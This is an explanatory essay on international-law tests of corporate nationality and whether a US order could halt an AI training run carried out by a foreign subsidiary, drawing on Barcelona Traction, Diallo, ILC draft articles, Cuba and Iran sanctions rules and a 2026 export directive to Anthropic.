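# Corporate nationality in international law and US control of foreign subsidiaries

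## How a US order could reach AI training abroad

Corporate nationality is the legal tie between a company and a state. Under international law, a company usually has the nationality of the state where it was incorporated, whoever owns its shares. The United States has long also claimed power over companies formed abroad if Americans own or control them. European governments and courts have contested that claim since the 1960s, though not consistently, in disputes over trade with China, the Soviet Union and Cuba.

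The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips, which can be in any country with enough electricity. Suppose that a US developer trains a model in another country, through a company formed there, and that US officials conclude the run is too dangerous to continue. They issue a halt order, which is a US government order to stop or pause a training run outside the United States. The host state, meaning the country where the data centre is located, may want the run to continue, perhaps because it paid for the building or because it objects to a foreign government giving orders on its territory. How far the host state can contest the order depends on whom the order addresses and on the US government's legal basis for regulating them.

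US politicians have already voiced concerns that could prompt such an order. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks, who sits on a committee that oversees export controls, wrote to senior officials that AI systems able to automate much of AI research may pose "new kinds of risks", Insurance Journal reported. He also pressed them to keep China from stealing model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Stopping a training run would go further than preventing theft. US law determines whether the country's emergency statutes allow such an order, but even if they do, the order would still raise questions of international law.

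### A Delaware parent and its foreign subsidiary

Take a developer incorporated in Delaware, the parent. It owns a separately incorporated company in the host state, the subsidiary, which trains a model in a local data centre full of chips that the US government licensed for export. The ownership can vary:

- Variant A: the parent owns the whole subsidiary, and the subsidiary runs the data centre.
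- Variant B: the subsidiary is a joint venture, and local investors hold the majority.
- Variant C: a local company owns the data centre, and the US developer is only a tenant there.

Each variant has a rough counterpart in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares who owns and who operates the main US-backed AI sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. For Variant A, the wholly owned subsidiary, the nearest match is the $5.3 billion cloud region that Amazon Web Services (AWS) planned to open in Saudi Arabia in 2026. US firms also planned their own sites in the UAE. Under a preliminary agreement with the US, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about 400,000 going to firms such as Microsoft and Oracle for infrastructure they deploy themselves. These examples fit Variant A only if the firms work through wholly owned local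 companies.

Variant B, the joint venture, resembles the "AI Zone" that AWS and HUMAIN announced in May 2025. HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Together the partners promised more than $5 billion for a site suited to large-scale training, but they did not disclose how they would split ownership, so the local majority in Variant B is an assumption. AWS will operate the cloud systems, and HUMAIN will build and run language models on them. A halt order there could therefore stop work on a Saudi state-owned company's model.

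Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is the best-known case of Variant C, in which a local owner has a US tenant. G42, an Emirati AI company close to the government, funds and owns the site, while OpenAI and Oracle are expected to operate the AI systems inside it. The site is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported a quiet redesign after the Iran war, and Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) described the new layout as a network of smaller, hardened sites. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still due to start up before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

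Real deals also mix the variants. Microsoft is a tenant in G42's data centres, where it runs its own cloud, but it also bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on the board. Chavez describes a general pattern of hybrid sovereignty in which Gulf governments pay for and house the machines, while US firms often keep control of the cloud operations and the access to advanced chips. The party able to carry out a halt order may therefore not be the one that owns the building. Whoever administers the computing cluster can end the training run with a command, though the building's owner can also stop it by cutting the power.

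### The power to make rules and the power to enforce them

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for several powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a handbook for US judges, separates them in the usual way. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for given persons or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its power to use official acts to compel compliance or punish disobedience. The power of courts to hear a case against someone falls between the two.

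A state may often make rules for conduct abroad, but in principle it may enforce them only at home. US agents would need the UAE's consent to switch off machines in an Abu Dhabi data centre or seize servers there to satisfy a US judgment, even if the United States had every right to make the underlying rule. They need no such consent to act against people and property inside the United States. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone for acts abroad that cause harm at home "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". A developer with its headquarters, bank accounts and executives in the United States is already within that power, so a halt order could have practical effects long before anyone settled whether it was lawful.

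A state needs a recognised link to a person or conduct to make rules about them. The clearest link is territory. Under the territoriality principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil, which favours the host state because the chips run there. The United States might still have a partial territorial claim if engineers in California launch and supervise the training run remotely, since part of the conduct would happen there.

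The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its nationals wherever they are. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), and other states widely accept it. The Court qualified it in *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), saying that the United States may govern its citizens in foreign countries when it does not infringe the rights of other nations or their nationals. A host state could cite that qualification against the United States. Applying the principle to companies also requires a test of corporate nationality. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States sometimes uses the law of incorporation, sometimes the principal place of business, and sometimes both.

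The other two links apply less clearly to a training run. Under the protective principle, a state may regulate a limited class of foreign conduct, by foreigners as well as nationals, that threatens its security or governmental functions. The standard examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's money and forging its official documents. Training a model is not among them, so the US government would have to argue for extending the principle. The effects doctrine, which is disputed, would let a state regulate foreign conduct that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home. US courts have accepted a version of it since 1945, when Judge Learned Hand applied it to a foreign aluminium cartel. The 1987 Restatement of foreign relations law, an influential American summary of the rules, covered conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" at home. A half-finished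 training run has had no such effect yet, and its developer intends no harm, so the US government would have to base its case for a halt order on a forecast of the effects.

The same Restatement added that a state should not regulate conduct when doing so would be unreasonable given another state's connection to it. A host state's lawyers could cite this test, but they could not count on an American court to apply it. The Supreme Court declined to apply it in a 1993 insurance case, and in 2004 it described such case-by-case balancing as "too complex to prove workable".

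The reach of a US order depends partly on whether the foreign operation is a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is a foreign office with no separate legal personality. If the Delaware company trains through a branch, the company doing the training is American, and the nationality principle covers it directly. The host state also has territorial jurisdiction over the branch, so two governments can lawfully give it contradictory instructions. A subsidiary is a separate legal person that exists under the host state's law. The International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970 is the usual authority for calling it a national of that state. To regulate it as an American company, the United States has to base its jurisdiction on the nationality of the subsidiary's owners, a claim known as control-based jurisdiction.

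### Whom an order could address

US officials would have a choice of addressees, and with each choice they would take on a different legal argument.

| Addressee | Link to the United States | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Incorporated in Delaware | May a state use its power over its own company to control what a foreign company does on foreign soil? |
| Subsidiary | American shareholders | Does American ownership or control bring a foreign company under US rules? |
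| Chip or cloud supplier | Often a US company; chips under US export licences | Do US rules follow goods and services abroad, and did the recipient accept them in the licence? |
| Individual staff | US citizenship, in some cases | May the United States forbid its citizens to do work that the host state permits? |

The parent is the obvious company for the US to order to stop the training, because its nationality is clear and its assets are within reach. Whether it can comply depends on who owns the subsidiary and the chips. In Variant A, the parent owns everything and can replace the subsidiary's directors if they refuse to stop. In Variant B, the local majority can outvote it. In Variant C, the parent rents the chips, so it can stop its own run but has no say over what the local owner does with them next.

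An order addressed to the subsidiary raises the question of corporate nationality most directly, and it may also be harder to enforce in court. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a multinational could not be sued over wrongs committed entirely abroad unless it was "essentially at home" where the court sat or the claims had some link to that place. A host-state subsidiary with no US business of its own could make a similar argument, though the US government would answer that the order itself provides the link.

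Officials could bypass the subsidiary by ordering its suppliers to act. In a project like the AI Zone, AWS operates the cloud systems, so an order that AWS suspend service would stop the training without any order to the joint venture. Orders to individuals would work less consistently. The nationality principle covers an American engineer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, but not Saudi or Emirati colleagues, who could continue the training run. In Variant C, the local owner of the data centre may have no American link except its chips, and an order to it would depend on the terms attached to those chips.

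### The directive to Anthropic of 12 June 2026

The closest precedent so far concerns access to finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic received the directive three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

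Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The department counted letting a foreign national use the models as such a transfer, wherever that person was, even if they were an Anthropic employee in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

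Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It complained publicly that the reason for the order was insufficient. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still complied, and negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

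The directive's basis in US law was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. It also cites a bill then before Congress that would have granted the power the department was already using. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Politicians abroad treated the shutdown as a matter of sovereignty. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau's warning that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". But European governments had little to contest under the law of corporate nationality, because Washington had given the order to a US company, in the United States, about that company's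 own product.

Officials could adapt the method to training abroad, although that was not at issue. Most of a host-state subsidiary's engineers will be foreign nationals. If the parent needed a licence to give them access to a model's code or weights, and the Commerce Department refused one, their work would stop without any order that mentioned training. The method would work less well once the subsidiary had everything it needed. For weights created on foreign servers and never held in the United States, the department would need a further argument, most likely about the chips.

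No US order against training AI abroad appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the Commerce Department took two related steps in November. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced US chips in foreign data centres. Operators that serve companies from countries including China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The department also extended licence requirements for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is aimed at Chinese and other restricted users, not at American developers training their own models abroad.

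Four days later President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he singled out a planned site in Finland and said the administration would not allow it, but also said that companies could build abroad if they paid. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Associated Press, 2026), he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told the officials who would have to carry out the plan. Such a tax would be easier to defend in international law than a halt order, because the US government would collect it at home from American companies. It would make foreign training more expensive, but a run already under way in a finished data centre could continue.

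## What decides the nationality of a company

If US officials address a halt order to the host-state subsidiary rather than its Delaware parent, they have to explain why a company formed under another country's law should obey. The answer depends partly on the subsidiary's nationality. States use three tests to decide nationality, and many use different tests for different purposes.

### Incorporation, seat and control

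Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. The United States and the United Kingdom use this test to decide which country's law governs a company's internal affairs, such as directors' powers and shareholders' votes. Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak (2026), in *Corporate National Identity*, describe it as a bright-line rule that offers certainty and choice. The drawback is that founders can choose a state where the company will do no business.

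The seat test has two versions. One uses the registered office, the official address a company gives when it registers. Most states require companies formed under their law to keep a registered office on their territory, so this version usually gives the same answer as the place of incorporation. The other uses the real seat, the place from which managers run the company. Many continental European countries traditionally used the real seat to decide which country's company law applied, although the European Court of Justice has restricted that use within the EU.

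Courts still use the real seat for other purposes. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from the German office of Jones Day, a US law firm. The firm existed under Ohio law and had its real seat in the United States, so it could not claim the constitutional rights of a domestic entity. A US developer's branch might be treated the same way. American courts apply a similar idea when they decide whether a dispute is between citizens of different US states. They treat a corporation as a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court defined the principal place of business as the "nerve center" where senior officers direct the corporation's activities.

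Under the control test, a company has the nationality of those who own or control it. The usual measure is a majority of the voting shares. But control can also come from a right to appoint directors, a contract or informal influence, so two officials applying the test to the same company can disagree. Governments use the test mostly in wartime and when they screen foreign investment, because they want to know whose instructions a company will follow.

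### Barcelona Traction

The leading authority on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Secondary sources cite different paragraphs of the judgment for different propositions, so this section gives paragraph numbers.

The facts are at paragraphs 8 to 24. Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911. By the outbreak of the Spanish Civil War, its subsidiaries, some Canadian and some Spanish, supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. Belgium said that Belgians had owned most of the shares since the years after the First World War, and put their holding at 88 per cent. Spain disputed this.

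The company had borrowed in sterling, and the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency it needed to pay its bondholders. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the bonds petitioned a court in Reus. Three days later the court declared the company bankrupt and ordered its assets seized. The officials in charge of the bankruptcy dismissed the subsidiaries' managers and appointed Spanish directors. The bankruptcy trustees later cancelled subsidiary shares held outside Spain, issued new ones, and moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In 1952 they sold the new shares at auction to a newly formed Spanish company.

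Canada protested to Spain for several years, made its last approach in 1955 and then dropped the matter. In 1962 Belgium brought the claim that the Court eventually decided. Belgium relied on diplomatic protection, a state's right to take up an injury to one of its nationals as its own claim against another state. Spain objected that the injured company was Canadian.

The Court began with domestic company law, because international law has no company law of its own. Under that law, it said at paragraph 41, a company and its shareholders have separate rights, and shareholders have no right to the company's assets while the company exists. A wrong to the company may well cost the shareholders money, but the Court held at paragraph 44 that only a breach of their rights, not harm to their interests, gives rise to a claim. Shareholders do have direct rights, including those listed at paragraph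 47 to receive declared dividends, vote at general meetings and share in what remains after liquidation. Belgium had not based its claim on these rights. A host state that stopped an American parent from voting its shares would interfere with them and could face a US claim.

At paragraph 70, the Court set out the traditional rule that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. The Court acknowledged that some states protect a company only if it has further links to them, such as a seat or centre of management on their territory, or a majority or substantial share of its stock owned by their nationals. It declined to make any of these a general requirement, because "no absolute test of the 'genuine connection' has found general acceptance". The phrase recalls the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, in which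 the Court refused to let Liechtenstein protect a man who had become its citizen but had few real ties to it. At paragraph 88, the Court concluded that only the company's national state may claim for a wrong to the company.

In paragraph 71, the Court complicated the rule by listing Barcelona Traction's other links with Canada, including its accounts, its share registers, many years of board meetings and more than half a century under Canadian law. Together these links amounted to "a close and permanent connection". The Court did not have to decide how to treat a company with only a certificate and an address in its state of incorporation. Judges Petrén and Onyeama stressed in a joint declaration that Belgium and Spain had agreed on the company's Canadian nationality, so the question of a genuine connection did not arise. US lawyers dealing with a shell company incorporated in the host state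 would start from the question the Court left open.

Commentators do not all list the same exceptions. At paragraph 64 the Court said the rule might be displaced if the company has ceased to exist or if its national state lacks the capacity to act for it. Neither exception applied, because Barcelona Traction was economically paralysed but still existed in law, and Canada had chosen to stop acting for it. Dugard's *Fourth report on diplomatic protection* (2003), written for the International Law Commission, keeps the first exception but replaces the second with the case in which the company's own state is the wrongdoer. The Court mentioned that theory only at paragraph 92, and left its validity open because Spain was not Barcelona Traction's national state.

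The Court also discussed "lifting the corporate veil", which means disregarding a company's separate legal personality. It noted that domestic courts do this to prevent fraud or the evasion of legal obligations (paragraph 56), and accepted that international law may do the same in special circumstances (paragraph 58). The US government could quote these paragraphs against a developer that had moved a training run into a foreign subsidiary to escape American rules. But they would give it limited help, because the Court was considering when shareholders might gain protection, not when their government might gain authority over the company.

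In Barcelona Traction, the International Court of Justice gave practical reasons for not generally letting shareholders' states claim for harm to a company (paragraphs 94 to 99). If they could, the owner of a single share would have as much right to protection as the owner of 90 per cent, and the competing claims could cause "confusion and insecurity in international economic relations". The Court added that people who set up a company abroad usually do so for tax or other advantages, and it saw nothing unfair in their bearing the risk of relying on a foreign state to protect the company. A host state could make much the same argument about a US developer that formed a local company to obtain land, electricity or subsidies.

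Belgium lost by fifteen votes to one, but the judges were divided over the rights of the shareholders' state. Dugard counts eight separate opinions, five of them in favour of some right for that state. Judge Gros thought the right to claim should belong to the state whose economy had actually suffered. Judge Padilla Nervo replied, in effect, that poorer countries needed protection from large investors and the governments that backed them.

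In a dispute over a halt order, the host state would be in Canada's position and the United States in Belgium's. The host state could bring its own claim for the subsidiary's injury, even if Americans owned every share. The parallel is incomplete because Belgium wanted compensation for shareholders, while the United States would be giving the company orders. Lawyers disagree about whether the 1970 rule covers such orders.

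### Diallo and draft Article 9

The rule is harder to justify when a company has only one owner, since there are no scattered shareholders and there is little risk of competing claims. The International Court of Justice faced roughly this situation in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007). Diallo was a Guinean who had settled in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He managed two companies there and, by Guinea's account, was directly or indirectly their only member. The Zairean authorities arrested and expelled him while the companies were trying to recover large debts. Guinea claimed for the harm to the companies as well as to Diallo, arguing that it was virtually impossible to distinguish him from them.

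In Diallo, the International Court of Justice rejected Guinea's claim on behalf of Diallo's companies by fourteen votes to one. It repeated at paragraph 61 that a company with its own legal personality has rights that it alone can protect, so only its national state may act for it. Guinea had asked for "protection by substitution", in which the shareholder's state acts for the company when the company's own state has injured it. At paragraph 89 the Court found no such exception in customary law, "at least at the present time". The companies were Congolese, so Guinea could pursue only Diallo's personal rights and his direct rights as a shareholder.

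The Court acknowledged that in the earlier *ELSI* case, one of its chambers had allowed the United States to bring a claim over Italy's treatment of an Italian company wholly owned by two American companies (para. 87). But the chamber had relied on a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, not on customary international law. The Court did not decide whether a narrower exception exists for companies that had to incorporate locally to do business there (para. 91). That exception could matter if a host state required American developers to form local companies and then took one over to keep a training run going.

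In its 2010 judgment on the merits, the Court found no breach of Diallo's rights as a shareholder. The *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Yusuf* (2010) called the state of the law unsatisfactory and *Barcelona Traction* "overtaken by events".

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and restates international law, had meanwhile tried to deal with shell companies. Article 9 of its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection starts from incorporation. It then gives a company the nationality of another state if all of these conditions are met:

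- Nationals of that state, or of other foreign states, control the company.
- The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
- The seat of management and the financial control are both in that other state.

If a company is managed from one foreign country and financially controlled from another, the state of incorporation keeps the right to protect it. Like the Court, the Commission worried about competing claims, and it wanted only one state at a time to have this right. The draft articles are not a treaty, so they do not bind states by themselves, but lawyers on both sides of a dispute would cite them.

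American ownership alone would therefore not bring a subsidiary within the exception. A subsidiary that runs a large data centre has substantial business in the host state, so it would keep that state's nationality even if its parent owned all the shares and took every important decision in California. Draft Article 10 also requires a company to have been a national of the claiming state continuously from the date of the injury to the date of the claim. If a developer moved a project into a new local company after a halt order, the host state could not claim for the harm already done.

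### Where control does count

The control test was first used in wartime. In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), a German tyre maker's subsidiary sued Daimler, an English carmaker, over an unpaid bill for tyres. The subsidiary was an English company, but Germans owned every share except one and all its directors lived in Germany. Daimler argued that paying the bill would be trading with the enemy. The House of Lords decided for Daimler on the narrow ground that the company secretary had no authority to start the lawsuit. But most of the judges also accepted that an English company could acquire "enemy character" if the people who actually controlled it lived in an enemy country or took instructions from the enemy.

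Lord Parker, whose speech became the standard statement of the rule, treated the company as an English company with an enemy character, not as a German one. He treated the shareholders' nationality as evidence of whose instructions the managers were likely to follow, but not as decisive.

Belgium and Spain both relied on wartime practice in their pleadings, but the International Court of Justice (1970) treated it as a special case. It explained that states had passed enemy-property laws as a form of economic warfare, to stop the enemy from hiding behind separate companies (para. 60). It added that to draw general conclusions from such laws would be "to court error" (para. 62).

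Investment law provides the main peacetime examples. The ICSID Convention of 1965 set up a centre in Washington for arbitration between states and foreign investors. Many investors work through a local company, which ordinarily could not bring an international claim against its own state. Article 25(2)(b) therefore allows a local company to count as foreign if foreigners control it and it has agreed with the host state to be treated that way.

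Tribunals take the requirement of foreign control seriously. In *Standing of Locally Incorporated Entities in International Investment Law*, Repousis traces a line of cases from *TSA Spectrum v. Argentina* (2008), in which the tribunal followed the chain of ownership to its end. A local company cannot claim as a foreign one if nationals of the host state control it. But if the same people bring the claim under the same convention through an intermediate company formed in the other treaty state, the tribunal may not look behind that company to see who controls it.

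A host state might well agree to treat a US-owned data-centre company as American under Article 25(2)(b). US officials could cite the agreement as an admission that the company is American, but it would be a weak one because that article limits the agreed nationality to the purposes of the Convention. The host state would have accepted that the company might sue it, without accepting US authority over the company.

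Control also appears in clauses that deny treaty benefits to shell companies. Under the United States' 2012 model investment treaty, a state may refuse protection to a company from the other treaty state if the company has no substantial business there and people from a third country, or from the refusing state itself, own or control it. These clauses support the incorporation test more than they undermine it, because negotiators need them only if a shell company would otherwise qualify through its place of incorporation. Older commercial treaties, such as the one the United States and the Netherlands signed in 1956, also start from the place of incorporation.

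The test of a company's nationality varies with the purpose it serves. Diplomatic protection works best when everyone can tell in advance which one state may protect a company, and the place of incorporation identifies that state. A government at war would rather treat a harmless company as an enemy than miss one the enemy runs, so it looks at control. Investment treaties use control to admit investors whom the general rule would exclude, or to exclude investors who have only a registered address in the treaty country. When governments regulate conduct abroad, two of them may give a company contradictory instructions, and a control test makes that more likely.

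US lawyers could reply that the exceptions are now so numerous that they have become the practice. Dugard reports that governments settling claims in bulk after 1970 relied more often on headquarters, control or majority shareholding than on incorporation alone. He also reports that Britain and the United States both require a real and substantial connection before they will take up a company's case. He concluded that such tests had more support than incorporation alone, but the Commission kept incorporation as its starting point. In *Diallo*, the International Court of Justice was not persuaded by the many investment treaties either. It remarked at paragraph 90 that special regimes "could equally show the contrary", presumably because states have little reason to write down what custom already provides.

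The argument from British and American practice also has a gap. A government that refuses to act for a company with no real link to it is choosing not to use a right it has. This does not imply that it gains rights over companies formed elsewhere.

### The variants under each test

The table shows how the tests apply to the main companies in each variant and to a shell company formed in the host state but run wholly from California.

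| Company | Incorporation | Seat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: wholly owned subsidiary | Host state | Host state, unless the parent's executives really run it from the United States | United States |
| Variant B: joint venture with a local majority | Host state | Probably host state | Host state, unless the US partner has decisive vetoes or operating powers |
| Variant C: local owner of the data centre | Host state | Host state | Host state |
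| Variant C: Delaware developer as tenant | United States | United States | United States |
| Shell company run from California | Host state | Host state by registered office, United States by central management | United States |

Only Variant C gives clear answers throughout. The United States can regulate the tenant as its own national but has no nationality-based claim over the building's owner. In Variant B, share ownership favours the host state, so US officials would have to look to the contracts instead. They might argue that an American partner with sole charge of the cloud systems has control in practice.

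Variant A is the most likely to cause a dispute. The host state can point to incorporation, the registered office and the location of the business, while the United States can point to ownership and perhaps the real seat. A developer can strengthen the host state's position at little expense by giving local directors real decisions to make and holding board meetings there.

The United States has its strongest case with the shell company. Americans control it, and its management and finances are both in California, so the dispute would be over whether it has "substantial business activities" in the host state. It may have no staff there but spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computation in a rented data centre. The host state would call that substantial. The United States would answer that the data centre's owner is doing business there, while the shell is only a customer. Draft Article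 9 sets no threshold that would settle this.

If the United States won a dispute over the shell company's nationality, the host state would lose the right to bring claims on the company's behalf but keep its territorial jurisdiction over the chips. The host state would also have only territorial jurisdiction if the developer had formed the shell company in a third country, such as the Cayman Islands.

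### Data location and government influence

Recent scholarship suggests that governments increasingly look beyond all three tests. Milhaupt and colleagues identify two newer ones. Under what they call the "data seat", officials classify a company by where its data is and who can access it. Under a government influence test, officials consider how much leverage a state has over the company's decisions, regardless of who owns the shares.

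TikTok's Chinese founder controlled its parent company, but the parent was formed in the Cayman Islands, global institutional investors held 60 per cent of the shares, and TikTok stored its data locally. Congress still declared in a 2024 law that a foreign adversary controlled the app. When the Supreme Court upheld the law, it focused on the risk that the Chinese authorities could obtain users' data or manipulate what Americans saw.

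A training run would be hard to assign to one country by its data seat. The training data and model weights may be on servers in Abu Dhabi, which suggests the UAE, while engineers in California have full access to them, which suggests the United States. Government influence is a clearer test for some Gulf projects. By that measure, a joint venture with the state-owned HUMAIN looks Saudi, even if AWS operates the cloud.

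The influence test becomes circular when applied to a wholly owned subsidiary. The US government can enforce a halt order by putting pressure on the parent, which can make the subsidiary stop. If that leverage were enough to make the subsidiary American, the power to enforce the order would also give the government the legal right to issue it. A host state has good reason to resist such a test. The main examples that Milhaupt and colleagues give come from national security reviews, domestic legislation and politics, not from claims between states. They are evidence of how governments behave towards companies, and do not displace the rule in *Barcelona Traction*.

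Host governments can use the same methods. Italy used its "golden power", a legal power to intervene in strategic companies, to strip the Chinese state-owned company Sinochem of its governance rights in the tyre maker Pirelli. Sinochem was Pirelli's largest shareholder and kept its shares, but control passed to an Italian shareholder. A Gulf or European government with a similar law could change who has control in Variant A without buying any shares, though the American parent would then have a complaint about its direct rights.

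Companies also have reasons to keep their nationality vague. In *Corporate National Identity*, a set of comments on the article by Milhaupt and colleagues, Shapira (2026) argues that influence is what matters in practice, and that companies and states both benefit when a company's public identity does not match who can quietly direct it. A company can present different identities to different audiences. A data-centre subsidiary, for example, may want to look American when it applies for chips and local when it applies for land and power. In a dispute over a halt order, each government could then cite the application that supports its case.

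## The US claim to regulate foreign companies that Americans control

To give orders to a host-state subsidiary as if it were American, US officials have to rely on who owns it. Their argument goes like this:

- A state may regulate its nationals wherever they are.
- A company that the state's nationals control is in substance theirs.
- The state may therefore regulate that company wherever it is.

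Almost no government disputes that a state may regulate its own nationals abroad. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), published by a private organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers called the American Law Institute, includes this power in section 402. The section covers nationals' "activities, interests, status, or relations" outside the state's territory. The word "interests" slightly supports the US claim, because an American parent's shares in a foreign company are an interest of an American national. But power over the shares does not include power over what the company does with its machines.

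The nationality principle covers a state's nationals, not everything they own. This is the weak point in the argument that the United States may regulate foreign companies because they belong to Americans. An American who owns a building in Abu Dhabi and employs Emirati engineers does not make the building US territory or the engineers US nationals. For the argument to work, American ownership must either make the company a US national or be a sufficient link for jurisdiction by itself.

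The Treasury has mostly avoided choosing between these. Its Cuba regulations include foreign subsidiaries in the definition of a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", without describing them as US nationals. In its Iran regulations, the Treasury puts them in a separate category from "United States persons", and so comes close to admitting that they are not US persons.

### From Latin America in 1942 to Cuba and Iran

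Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, reproduced in govinfo's *War and National Defense*, lets the government regulate transactions by anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States." The section does not define that phrase, so Treasury officials defined it.

The Treasury issued Public Circular No. 18 on 30 March 1942, after American companies in Latin America asked how to treat enemy nationals. The text is in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Executive Order No. 8389, as Amended, and Regulations Issued Pursuant Thereto* (1942). The circular covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, along with their agents, subsidiaries and affiliates. Companies that disobeyed risked frozen assets, prosecution or a place on the Treasury's blacklist. In a press release issued with the circular, the Treasury complained of "cloaking", in which Axis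 firms paid intermediaries to place orders for them, sometimes in the names of relatives and employees.

*Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Li, 2022) cites the circular as an early case of the US claim and quotes a version that reaches companies "wherever organized or doing business". The text that the New York bank sent out was narrower, applying only to people and companies in the Western Hemisphere and only to their dealings with enemy nationals. The circular is therefore a weak precedent for peacetime orders to companies anywhere in the world, especially since the International Court of Justice has warned against drawing general conclusions from wartime laws.

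The Cuba regulations dropped both limits. In the government's online text as of 10 June 2026, eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) includes any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or companies own or control. A foreign company owned by a French national living in New York would therefore qualify. Even if control decides a company's nationality, the nationality principle cannot explain that result, because the owner is not a US national.

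The Cuba rule binds the subsidiary itself, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, has enforced it that way. In 2014 it pursued CWT, a Dutch travel company, for arranging trips to and from Cuba. CWT's business units had arranged the travel mostly outside the United States, but Americans had owned a majority of its shares since 2006. The company settled for almost $6 million, so no court ruled on whether OFAC had jurisdiction. In 2016 a Cayman Islands subsidiary of the US oil services company Halliburton also settled a Cuba case on its own behalf, according to *Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert 2020).

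For Iran, Congress took a different approach. In OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), the agency added a ban on dealings with Iran by foreign companies that Americans own or control, as a statute of that year required. The current rule in eCFR forbids such a company to engage knowingly in any transaction with the Iranian government, or with anyone under its jurisdiction, that would be illegal for an American. A US person owns or controls a foreign company for this purpose if it does any of the following:

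- holds at least 50 per cent of the equity, by vote or value;
- holds a majority of the seats on the board;
- otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

The penalty falls on the American owner and can reach the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. In 2019 the US company Kollmorgen settled because its Turkish affiliate had sent employees to Iran to service machines. Li reads the rule as limiting penalties to the parent. The text is slightly unclear on this point, because a general clause in the same regulations allows a civil penalty against "any person" who violates a sanctions prohibition.

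If officials copied the Iran definition into a halt order, the order would clearly cover the wholly owned subsidiary in Variant A. It would also cover a joint venture split equally between an American and an Emirati partner, although the UAE could use the same test to call that company Emirati. In Variant B, officials would again have to rely on the US partner's contracts. The definition would not cover the local owner of the data centre in Variant C.

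US practice is more limited than these examples suggest. Most modern US sanctions apply to American citizens, permanent residents, companies formed in the United States and anyone in the country, but not to foreign subsidiaries. The main exceptions are the sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and even there officials have sometimes licensed trade by foreign subsidiaries. They allowed some to do business with Cuba until the early 1990s. After the 2015 nuclear agreement they allowed US-owned foreign companies to deal with Iran, then revoked the permission in June 2018. Li points out that a government that licenses trade still assumes it has the power to forbid it.

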